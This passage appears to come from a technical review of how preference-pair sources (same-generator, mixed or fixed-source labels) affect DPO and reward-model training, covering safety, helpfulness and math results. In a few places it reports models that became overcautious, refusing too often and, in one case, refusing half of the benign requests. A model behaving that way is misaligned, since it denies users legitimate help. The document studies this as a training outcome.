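Curci and colleagues tried this on answers to grade-school math problems from two fixed pairs of generators. They measured 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, but not length. The classifier scored a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for the other. The formatting features don't measure whether an answer is correct, so a classifier that uses only them gives much better evidence of a source cue than one that uses the whole text. The evidence isn't perfect, because a stronger model may also format its answers more appropriately.

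For safety data, a natural version of the classifier test would compare only refusals. If a classifier can easily tell GPT-4o's refusals from the trained model's, the two sets differ in something other than whether they are safe.

### Three controls that did not help

Wang and colleagues also tried removing suspected cues one at a time from the "human-chosen over self" pairs. The starting rate of 0.51 matches the result for Llama-2-7B, so they probably ran these tests only on that model.

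| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Match the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses | 0.49 |
| Remove speaker labels, list symbols and other formatting debris | 0.60 |
| Keep only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 0.53 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance with 100 prompts. The sample is also too small to rule out a real ten-point improvement from length matching or relevance filtering.

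The length control was weak because it matched average lengths rather than the lengths within each pair. If every chosen response has 100 words, while half the rejected ones have 20 and half have 180, the averages are equal but length still always identifies the chosen response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports much better results from making the two responses in each pair equally long. On SafeRLHF pairs where the safer response was chosen, this raised the share of safe responses to AdvBench from 45.2% to 82.1% for a Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for a Llama model. The paper attributes the gain to the opening words, where a refusal first differs from a harmful answer, so the gain may have little to do with hiding which model wrote each response.

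Even a good control for one cue may achieve little, because the cues are redundant. Suppose a learner has nine independent cues, each pointing to the chosen response 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 90% of the time, and removing one cue only lowers that to 87%. A developer who cleans up formatting should therefore rerun the classifier to see whether the pairs have become harder to separate. Wang and colleagues do not report doing this.

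The controls also left the labels fixed by source. If the main problem was that the model's own refusals were labeled as rejected, removing cues from the text would not have fixed it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt remedies that target a single cue, but it provides much less evidence about rewriting all responses in a common style or labeling each response on its merits.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) takes a different approach that doesn't require naming the cues. It was designed for teaching facts, with one template for all chosen responses and one model writing all rejected ones. The method assumes that every pair pushes the model in the same style direction $s$, and that a share $p$ of pairs also push it in a useful direction, $g$ on average. It reverses the training direction on the style-only pairs and gives them weight $w = p/(1-p)$, so the average push is

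$$p\,(g+s) - (1-p)\,w\,s = p\,g$$

The style term is guaranteed to cancel completely, whatever it consists of, but only at the start of training and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The method also made the model repeat itself endlessly until its developers excluded the token that ends a response. A safety version could use pairs in which both responses refuse as the style-only group.

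### Later evidence from safety training

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They ran DPO on three models with 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and repeated each run with three random seeds. One version used the dataset's own response pairs, written by Alpaca-7B. For the other, they sampled 50 responses per prompt from the model being trained and used two scoring models to pick a safe, helpful response and a harmful or unhelpful one.

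The share of harmful responses to AdvBench fell from 66.3% to 58.1% for an Alpaca model and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna. For Mistral it was near zero either way. Both versions use same-generator pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare them with mixed-source pairs. On-policy sampling may not explain much of the gain. The Alpaca model improved most, and it is a reproduction of the model that wrote the dataset's pairs, which suggests that how the responses were selected mattered more than which model wrote them.

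Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two kinds of chosen response for a small chat model from the Chinese company Bilibili. The rejected response was the model's own answer. The chosen one was either a human-written refusal from a curated collection or a refusal the model wrote when instructed to refuse. Only the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

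Refusing too often is the opposite of the failure Wang and colleagues found, even though both teams always labeled an outside text as better than the model's own. The model may be learning the habits of whichever source is always preferred, which would explain both results. A collection of stock refusals would teach it to refuse, while SafeRLHF's preferred responses, which were only the better of two, may teach it to answer.

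Wang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Over-refusal did occur in one version of the Portuguese model that Menezes and colleagues trained with supervised fine-tuning. It refused all 16 harmful test requests, but also half of the 34 requests it should have answered.

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities, is less directly comparable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that a student became safer when the teacher corrected the student's own outputs than when the student learned from text the teacher had written. Learning from the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training. However, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that removing self-generated data from the teacher's training lowered general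 ability but left safety about the same. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that the kind of pairs a model needs changes during training, so a result from one stage may not hold at another.

Some developers already build safety pairs from a single model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per safety prompt from the model about to be trained and having a larger model score them from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. This filter matters because one model's responses can be too alike to teach much. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers sampled a safety-trained Mixtral model's responses to 3,000 prompts and found that the chosen and rejected reasoning followed the safety policies almost equally well.

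## Helpfulness training experiments with one generator or several

The models in the safety experiments may have benefited from pairs in which one model wrote both responses, or from training on their own text. Helpfulness experiments can separate these two explanations because some include pairs written entirely by one other model. Models usually benefited from training on their own responses. Using a single generator made little difference once researchers selected the mixed pairs, whose responses came from different models, just as carefully. Some weaker models learned more from mixed pairs.

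### Pairs from the model itself, another model or two models

Huang and Goyal used DPO to train three small chat models on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each same-generator pair, one model wrote five responses, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The generator was either the model about to be trained or one of three larger models. For each mixed pair, two models wrote one response each and ArmoRM chose between them. A fixed-source version used the same mixed pairs but always labeled the stronger model's response as chosen.

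The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, the percentage of comparisons the model wins after a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. The standard error of a rate near 20% is roughly 1.4 points, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance.

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
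|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| The model's own | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| Llama-3-8B only | 19.59 | 27.81 | 25.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B only | 15.89 | 24.57 | 25.13 |
| Mistral-7B only | 15.49 | 19.43 | 22.96 |
| Mixed, one response from each model | 14.13 | 20.01 | 22.36 |
| Mixed, selected from five responses from each model | 16.20 | 21.72 | 24.41 |
| Mixed, fixed-source labels | 13.26 | 10.31 or 17.79 | 16.81 |

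The mixed pairs came from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B for the two Llama models, and from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for Gemma-2B.

Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B did best when trained on their own responses. Llama-3.2-1B did about as well on Gemma's pairs as on its own, and 5 points better on pairs from Llama-3-8B, a larger model in the same family. It did slightly worse on Mistral's pairs than on the mixed ones, even though both responses in each Mistral pair came from the same model, so authorship could not serve as a cue. The choice of generator changed Llama-3.2-1B's score by 8 points, far more than the choice between one generator and two.

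The first mixed row understates how well mixed pairs can perform, because its responses were single samples while the same-generator pairs were the best and worst of five. For a fairer baseline, reported in an appendix, Huang and Goyal took five responses from each of the two models and chose the cross-model pair with the largest difference in reward. This raised the win rate by about 2 points for all three models.

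With that change, mixing two generators gave close to the average of training on each one alone. Llama-2-7B scored 16.2 with mixed pairs, against an average of 15.7 for Gemma-only and Mistral-only pairs. Llama-3.2-1B scored 21.7 against 22.0, and Gemma-2B scored 24.4 against 24.2. The comparison favors the mixed pairs, though, because they come from ten candidates per prompt instead of five and their average reward difference is nearly twice as large. That larger difference could hide a small penalty from source cues.

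The models' own pairs still beat the fairer mixed baseline by 6.2, 1.1 and 2.6 points. This suggests that on-policy text helps in a way that doesn't depend on removing source cues.

Picking the best and worst responses doesn't always help DPO, though. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports several cases in which two random responses out of six worked better than the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. That paper calls such pairs off-policy because the model wrote them before training started. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, likewise use "on-policy" only for text from the current model. By this stricter definition, the "own" pairs in the table are on-policy only at the first training step.

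The advantage of training on a model's own pairs also didn't extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-2-7B scored 23.3% before training, 21.5% after training on its own pairs and 22.2% after training on the one-sample mixed pairs. Training with fixed-source labels lowered the score to 18.6%.

### What fixed-source labels taught

Gemma's responses already won about 70% of the judged Gemma-Mistral pairs, so always labeling them as better changed only about 30% of the labels. This lowered Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score by about 1 point. The same kind of change to Gemma-2B's Llama-Mistral pairs lowered its score by 5.6 points.

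The size of the loss for Llama-3.2-1B is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. The main table reports 10.31 for Gemma over Mistral, but the appendix reports 17.79 for that dataset and 10.31 for the one in which Gemma's response is always chosen over Llama-3-8B's. The main table probably combines two rows by mistake, since its AlpacaEval scores match the appendix row for Gemma over Llama-3 and its other scores match the row for Gemma over Mistral. If so, all three models improved a little on the length-controlled rate when a stronger model's response was always chosen over Mistral's, contrary to the paper's conclusion that fixed-source labels left models worse than before training.

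In the Gemma-over-Llama-3 dataset, ArmoRM scored Gemma's responses higher by 0.022 on average, slightly more than the average gap in the judged Gemma-Mistral pairs. Most of the labels were therefore probably right by ArmoRM's standard, yet Llama-3.2-1B fell from 14.15 to 10.31. Wrong labels may explain much of the harm in the safety experiments, but they don't easily explain this drop. However, ArmoRM may be biased toward Gemma's style.

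In a pilot experiment, Huang and Goyal saw a model pick up source cues. After they trained Llama-2-7B to prefer Gemma's responses over Mistral's, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and most of the rest were formatting marks for bold type and bullet points. The same marks were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

They saw a similar failure on GSM8K when the preference labels always favored human solutions over Llama-2-7B's own. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat nonsensical calculations full of digits. Few of these labels can have been wrong, since the model initially solved less than a quarter of the problems.

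Using a judge to label the pairs seems to prevent most of this. GPT-4o-mini compared responses to 200 AlpacaEval prompts from before and after training and listed the three most prominent differences. For Llama-2-7B, 19% of the differences were improvements in qualities such as correctness or helpfulness when the source model determined the labels. When a judge chose the labels, the share was 29% for mixed pairs and 29–30% for same-generator pairs.

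Curci and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed-source and judged labels with other generators. They took a dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, then had a larger and a smaller model from one family rewrite every pair from scratch. Training on the judged data raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on the fixed-source data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged across several pairs of generators. Models trained on fixed-source data ranked about 27% more of their training pairs correctly but gained less on benchmarks.

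Using more generators helped three of four models even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the response from the higher tier. Using these nine generators instead of a single pair raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, with a small benefit for Qwen1.5-4B and none for Mistral-7B. All four models still did much worse than with the judged data. The extra generators presumably helped because no single model's style was always preferred.

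Fixed-source labels have also worked well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used 21 datasets in which a larger model's response was always labeled as better than a smaller one's, with pairs such as 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. Performance improved as the quality gap grew, up to a point. Both this study and the one by Curci and colleagues paired models from the same family, so a narrower difference in style can't explain why their results disagree. The size of the trained models may explain it, since the successful experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model and most of those Curci and colleagues trained were smaller.

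### Choosing pairs with fewer incidental differences

Huang and Goyal suggest that a pair teaches more when useful differences make up a larger share of all the differences between its responses. They measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the two. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the model's log probabilities for the two responses before training. The average reward differences in this study are about 0.01 to 0.04, and for values this small $\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5$ is close to $r_\Delta/4$. DCRM is therefore roughly the reward difference per unit of distance, and halving the distance raises it about as much as doubling the reward difference.

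Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59). This was somewhat stronger than the correlations for edit distance (−0.51), log-probability difference (−0.55) or reward difference (0.43) alone. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations.

DCRM is an imperfect measure of source cues. Its $p_\Delta$ term depends on the model in training and tends to be small for text the model wrote itself, so on-policy pairs tend to score higher for that reason alone. DCRM also failed to predict the best result in the table. Llama-3.2-1B's own pairs had about twice the DCRM of the Llama-3-8B pairs but produced a win rate 5 points lower.

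DCRM worked better as a way of selecting pairs. Huang and Goyal went back to the five responses per model and picked the pair with the highest DCRM, still requiring each mixed pair to contain responses from two different models. Compared with the fairer mixed baseline, this raised the win rate from 16.2 to 16.8 for Llama-2-7B, from 21.7 to 24.5 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 24.4 to 26.1 for Gemma-2B. Llama-3.2-1B now did better when trained on mixed pairs than on its own pairs selected the usual way, and equally well on either set when both were selected with DCRM.

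Re-pairing takes little extra work once the responses have reward scores, and it can't introduce errors because it doesn't change the text. But pairing similar responses helps only if they also differ in quality. When the researchers dropped the reward term and picked the most similar of Llama-2-7B's own responses, the model's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8.

### When mixed pairs taught more

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares UltraFeedback's mixed pairs with pairs that each model wrote itself. It runs two consecutive rounds of DPO and tries both kinds of data in each. The results are again length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, but they use a different judge, so they aren't comparable with Huang and Goyal's.

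| Training | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Mixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Mixed, then mixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Mixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then mixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, gained about three times as much from its own pairs as from the mixed ones. Zephyr, which had only been trained on example responses, gained more than twice as much from mixed pairs as from its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses, but its win rates are so low that the 1.6-point drop could be chance.

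The selection rules favored the mixed pairs here, the opposite of the bias in Huang and Goyal's main comparison. The mixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, where the chosen response was the one GPT-4 rated highest of four and the rejected response was one of the other three at random. Each same-model pair was just two samples from that model. PairRM, a small preference model, relabeled both kinds of pair, which made the labels consistent but didn't remove the mixed pairs' advantage in selection.

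The researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3. It scored 13.5, almost the same as with its own pairs and far below the 20.8 it reached with mixed pairs.

To explain these results, the paper divides preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about what people prefer and benefits from diverse responses. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it benefits more from high-quality ones. To find a model's stage, the researchers take two of its responses and two from the mixed dataset for each of 2,000 prompts, and PairRM compares each of the model's responses with each of the mixed ones. If the model's own responses win more than half of these comparisons, the paper recommends training on them, and otherwise on the mixed data.

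This rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 DPO cases, including tests on small Qwen and Pythia models. The exception was Zephyr after a first round of training on its own pairs, when its responses won 58% of comparisons but mixed data helped it more.

Response quality can't fully explain the rule about which source a model should learn from. GPT-4 preferred Llama-3's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, but Zephyr learned less from Llama-3's. Quality may still be part of the explanation, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

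The paper credits diversity, which it measures by how much the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the two responses in a pair differ. DCRM uses almost the same quantity but treats it as noise. Neither study varies this quantity while holding the quality difference constant, so they don't settle the disagreement. UltraFeedback's pairs match the best of four models' answers with another model's answer, and they may have helped Zephyr because those two answers differ more in quality than two Llama-3 samples do.

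Zephyr may also have benefited from picking up the house style of the models in the pool. Before DPO, its responses averaged less than half the length of Llama-3's, and training on mixed pairs more than doubled their length. If the models in the pool wrote better chat answers than Zephyr, imitating their style would improve its results even if it learned little about judging quality.

The evidence that different data helps at different stages of training is also mixed. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from its first round on mixed pairs and 3.0 from its second, but the smaller gain may come from repetition, since the second round appears to have used the same pairs and repeated data usually helps less. Training order provides better evidence. Zephyr reached 33.3 when trained on mixed pairs first and its own pairs second, but only 22.2 in the reverse order.

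Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a mechanism that could account for some of this. They derive how one small training step changes the implicit reward $f$ of a response $y$:

$$f_{t+1}(x,y)-f_t(x,y) \approx 2\alpha\,\big[P_w(y\mid x)-P_{w,t}(y\mid x)\big]\,p(x,y)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

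The step size is $\alpha$. $P_w$ is the true probability that $y$ beats the responses it is compared with, $P_{w,t}$ is the model's current estimate of $P_w$, and $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear together in the data. The last factor measures how strongly the reward responds to changes in the model's parameters.

If a good response never appears in the data, $p(x,y)$ is zero and DPO does not directly make it more likely. A weak model that trains only on its own samples may therefore have few good responses to reinforce, while a strong model has plenty. The formula treats each response separately, but training a real network also changes the probability of similar text. Kim and colleagues saw a response that resembled the chosen one become more likely after a training step.

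### Evidence from separate reward models

All of these experiments used DPO. No published study seems to have trained separate reward models on same-generator and mixed pairs, with all else equal, and then tested them on unseen generators or used them to train a language model. Razin and colleagues compared separate and implicit reward models on the same data, but did not vary the generators in this way.

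The closest theoretical work is by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They analyze a reward model trained on the best of $N$ responses from one generator, paired with another response from the same generator. In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent sample. If no individual response is very likely and there are no ties, their result reduces to

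$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the generator's responses to that prompt that are no better than $y$. The learned reward ranks the generator's responses correctly, but the gaps between scores depend on who the generator is. With $N=5$, suppose two answers are at the 50th and 90th percentiles of a strong model's output. The gap between them is $4\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx 2.35$, so the reward model would give the better answer a 91% chance of winning. If the same two answers are at a weak model's 98th and 99th percentiles, the gap is 0.04 and the chance is 51%.

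Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a generator whose responses often fall between those the reward model will later compare. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data support this. If the reward model must judge both weak and strong systems, a single generator is unlikely to cover the whole range. Pooling same-generator pairs from several models could cover more of it without letting authorship predict the label, but the formula above does not strictly apply to pooled pairs.

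Reward models trained on one generator can also fail during optimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies reward models whose training responses all came from the language model's starting version. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, the reward model scores text that is less and less like its training data, and its estimates become unreliable. The paper's method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old responses that the current language model has become more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarization and chat.

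The correction requires the probability that the original generator assigned to every training response. Developers can easily calculate it when they have the generator, but they usually can't when the pairs include text from closed commercial models. This gives same-generator data a practical advantage unrelated to source cues. The experiment had no mixed-generator version, so it doesn't show which kind of data makes a reward model more robust to begin with.

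Other reward-model datasets mix generators without testing a single generator for comparison. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) collected one response per prompt from each of six models and compared all 15 possible pairs. It labeled the pairs without assuming that the stronger model's response was better. The two responses in each pair still came from different models, so the reward model could learn which models tended to win.

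One more response from each of those models would make the missing comparison possible. Twelve responses to a prompt give 6 same-generator pairs and 60 mixed ones. Researchers could train one reward model on each kind of pair, with the same judge, number of pairs and average quality difference, and test both on responses from a seventh model. They could also train a language model against each reward model to see whether either one pushes it toward a particular generator's style.

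## How much quality difference one generator can supply

When one model writes both answers, developers can widen the quality gap by sampling many answers and keeping the best and the worst. This requires a good judge, and it fails on prompts where the model always makes the same mistake. Pairing a large model's answers with a small model's provides a quality gap without a judge, but the trained model then also learns any other differences between the two models' answers.

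### What extra samples buy

Suppose the quality of one model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ independent answers is $d_n s$, where $d_n$ is the average range of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $d_n$ is 1.13 for two answers, 2.33 for five and 3.53 for 16. Going from two answers to five roughly doubles the expected gap, while going from five to 16 increases it by only about 50%.

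Now take one answer each from two models with the same spread, whose average quality differs by $s$. The stronger model writes the better answer 76% of the time. If a perfect judge picks the better answer in every pair, the average gap is

$$s\left[\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-1/4} + 2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1\right] \approx 1.40\,s$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single model beats that with three samples, which give 1.69$s$. To match the best and worst of five, the two models would have to differ by about 2.3$s$ on average.

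Real judges make mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality among one model's answers to a prompt. If the errors are random, the scores are spread $1/\rho$ times as widely as quality, and a one-point lead in score corresponds to an average lead of only $\rho^2$ points in quality. The average true gap between the answers the judge ranks best and worst is therefore $\rho\, d_n s$. The table gives this gap in units of $s$, counting wrongly labeled pairs as negative.

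| How the pair is formed | Perfect judge | $\rho = 0.71$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from one model | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Best and worst of 5 from one model | 2.33 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| Best and worst of 16 from one model | 3.53 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| One answer from each of two models, judged | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| The same two models, stronger always chosen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

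With the weakest judge, always choosing the stronger model's answer works better than judging the two answers. Judges this weak are realistic, because if Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers made independent errors of the same size, their 63% agreement implies that each group's judgments have a correlation of roughly 0.63 with true quality.

A judge's biases are worse than its random errors, because picking the best and worst of more samples widens differences in any style the judge favors, as well as the difference in quality. If a judge favors longer answers, the answer it ranks best will tend to be longer than the one it ranks worst, and this length gap will be about three times as large with 16 samples as with two.

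### Prompts a model almost always fails or gets right

The normal distribution poorly describes the quality of answers to a math problem, which are either right or wrong. If a model is right with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$.

| Success rate | 2 samples | 5 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
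| 10% or 90% | 18% | 41% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 5% | 15% |

Two models of different ability are much more likely than one model to supply both a correct and a wrong answer. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, sampling one answer from each gives a correct answer from the stronger model and a wrong one from the weaker in 81% of pairs. A single model with a 10% success rate needs 16 samples to produce both a correct and a wrong answer that often.

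On the remaining prompts, a reward model or human judge will still rank one answer best and another worst. If all the answers are wrong, the choice depends on partial progress at best, and otherwise on length, tone or chance. Developers can drop these prompts, just as the LLM-jp team dropped safety pairs whose best and worst scores were less than a point apart. The dataset then covers mostly problems of medium difficulty for that generator.

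### The case for pairing a large model with a small one

Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, shows what a strong judge and strong generators cost. It collected responses to 271,000 prompts from models of up to about 70 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to score them. It then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

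*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the original prompts and starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed everything else that required heavy computation. In the best version, Qwen2.5-3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks after DPO, next to the average for the model that wrote the chosen responses.

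| Training pairs | Trained model | Chosen generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | – |
| Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | – |

Training on the best weak pairs worked about as well as training on the Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated the weak pairs' chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The weak pairs' 0.4-point lead in the training results means little, because both teams picked the best of several random seeds. The trained model also far outscored its teacher, Qwen2.5-3B, on AlpacaEval, rising from 12.2 to 36.1 against the teacher's 17.8.

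GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and using them didn't improve the average. In the normal example, an 80% win rate corresponds to two models about 1.2$s$ apart. One model could produce that large a difference with two or three samples and a good judge, so the main advantage of the large-small pair is that it can be labeled without a judge.

In this study's 21 large-small datasets, all from Qwen2.5 models, the benefit of a wider quality gap leveled off at an average gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale. If the same threshold holds for same-generator pairs, a model could reach it with five samples and a perfect judge if the standard deviation of its answers' quality on a prompt is at least 0.24 points. With a judge at $\rho = 0.71$, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.33 points. A developer can measure this spread before choosing a generator.

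DPO made Tülu worse when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in a pair became less probable during training, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing answers that were much better than Tülu's own. Same-generator pairs from a very strong model could have this problem too, which may partly explain why Zephyr learned so little from pairs written entirely by Llama-3.

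These results are hard to reconcile with those of Curci and colleagues, who found that large-small pairs did far worse than judged ones. Length could partly explain the difference. In their Qwen3 and Gemma data, the chosen response was longer in 81–87% of pairs, so length alone predicted most labels. In the successful Qwen2.5 data, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo2 pairs had almost no length difference and still gave poor results, so other cues must also matter.

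### From three headings to eighty-one

The same researchers ran a small experiment to isolate what a model learns from a preference pair in DPO. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer with an exact number of bold section headings, checked the count automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
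|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model toward the three headings in its training responses, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two made it write far more than three. This is good evidence that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it has nothing to learn from either one alone, as it must to benefit from the weak Qwen pairs.

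It is also a warning, because a heading count is only style. In the answer the researchers print, the model put bold marks around almost every word. The response with more headings always won, so the model could not learn from the data when to stop. One model wrote all of these responses, so the experiment also confirms that style can get back into same-generator pairs. Real pairs differ in many ways at once and rarely this consistently, and the researchers tuned the training settings on held-out prompts, so 81 is probably near the upper end of what such a difference can produce.

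Their theory has the same two sides. They analyze a linear classifier $\theta_0$ trained to prefer the labels of a better teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a worse one $\theta_r$. On average, training moves it in the direction

$$v_\Delta = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Since $\theta_c$ is closer to the correct classifier, $v_\Delta$ always points partly toward it, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of $v_\Delta$ comes from the teachers' errors and does little damage if those errors are unrelated to the student's and training stops early enough. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

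The weak point of same-model pairs is their reliance on random sampling. A large and a small chat model, by contrast, differ in particular habits consistently across prompts, and a student model may already have some of those habits.

### Whether the gap or the chosen response matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the same Tülu model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about chosen responses. A reward model ranked five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. With the worst response always rejected, raising the chosen one from second-worst to best increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected one varied.

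A more controlled test kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average reward gap from 1.34 to 4.51 this way added 0.8 points, while raising the quality of the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap added 7 to 9 points.

The paper argues that a model can't be expected to become much better than the chosen responses, but its formula, which has the same form as the earlier one for the optimal DPO model, doesn't imply this. The formula reduces to copying the chosen responses when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected ones. With other settings, the model can go well past the chosen responses, as the heading experiment and the Qwen pairs show.

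The two studies are easier to reconcile if the quality of the chosen responses matters mostly when they are worse than what the trained model can write itself. With the Qwen pairs, gains flattened once the chosen generator was about as good as Tülu, and the lower UltraFeedback tiers may have been worse than Tülu. I doubt this explains everything, because the AlpacaEval win rate also rose by more than 5 points between the two highest tiers. However, AlpacaEval is unusually sensitive to how an answer reads, and accuracy on grade-school math rose by only 1.1 points from the lowest chosen tier to the highest. The tiers also mixed responses from different generators, so a higher tier may have differed in style as well as having better content.

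For a developer with one generator, chosen quality depends on the number of samples. The best of five answers is on average 1.16$s$ above the generator's mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77$s$ above it. In the two-model example, the judged winner averages 1.20$s$ above the weaker model's mean, so five samples from the weaker model alone give nearly as good a chosen response and a wider gap. (No number of samples will produce an answer the generator can't write.)

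The choice of rejected response seems to matter less. Pairing the best of five with a random one of the other four, instead of the worst, shrinks the gap from 2.33$s$ to 1.45$s$ and leaves the chosen response unchanged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which the two methods performed about equally well.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A pool of 16 answers contains 120 possible pairs, and human labels cost far more than extra samples. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out which pairs deserve a label when the developer has to choose before seeing any. They prove that after $n$ labels, the trained model's expected shortfall from the best achievable one is roughly proportional to

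$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right), \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

For each pair, $g$ measures how the difference between the two implicit rewards changes with each of the model's parameters. $\Sigma_D$ averages this over the labeled pairs, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse, excluding directions about which the pairs provide no information. $I$ gives more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output. Near-duplicate answers have $g$ close to zero, so even a large number of labels on them provides almost no information. In the earlier linear example, same-generator pairs provide no information about the source weight $b$, because its entry in $g$ is zero for every such pair.

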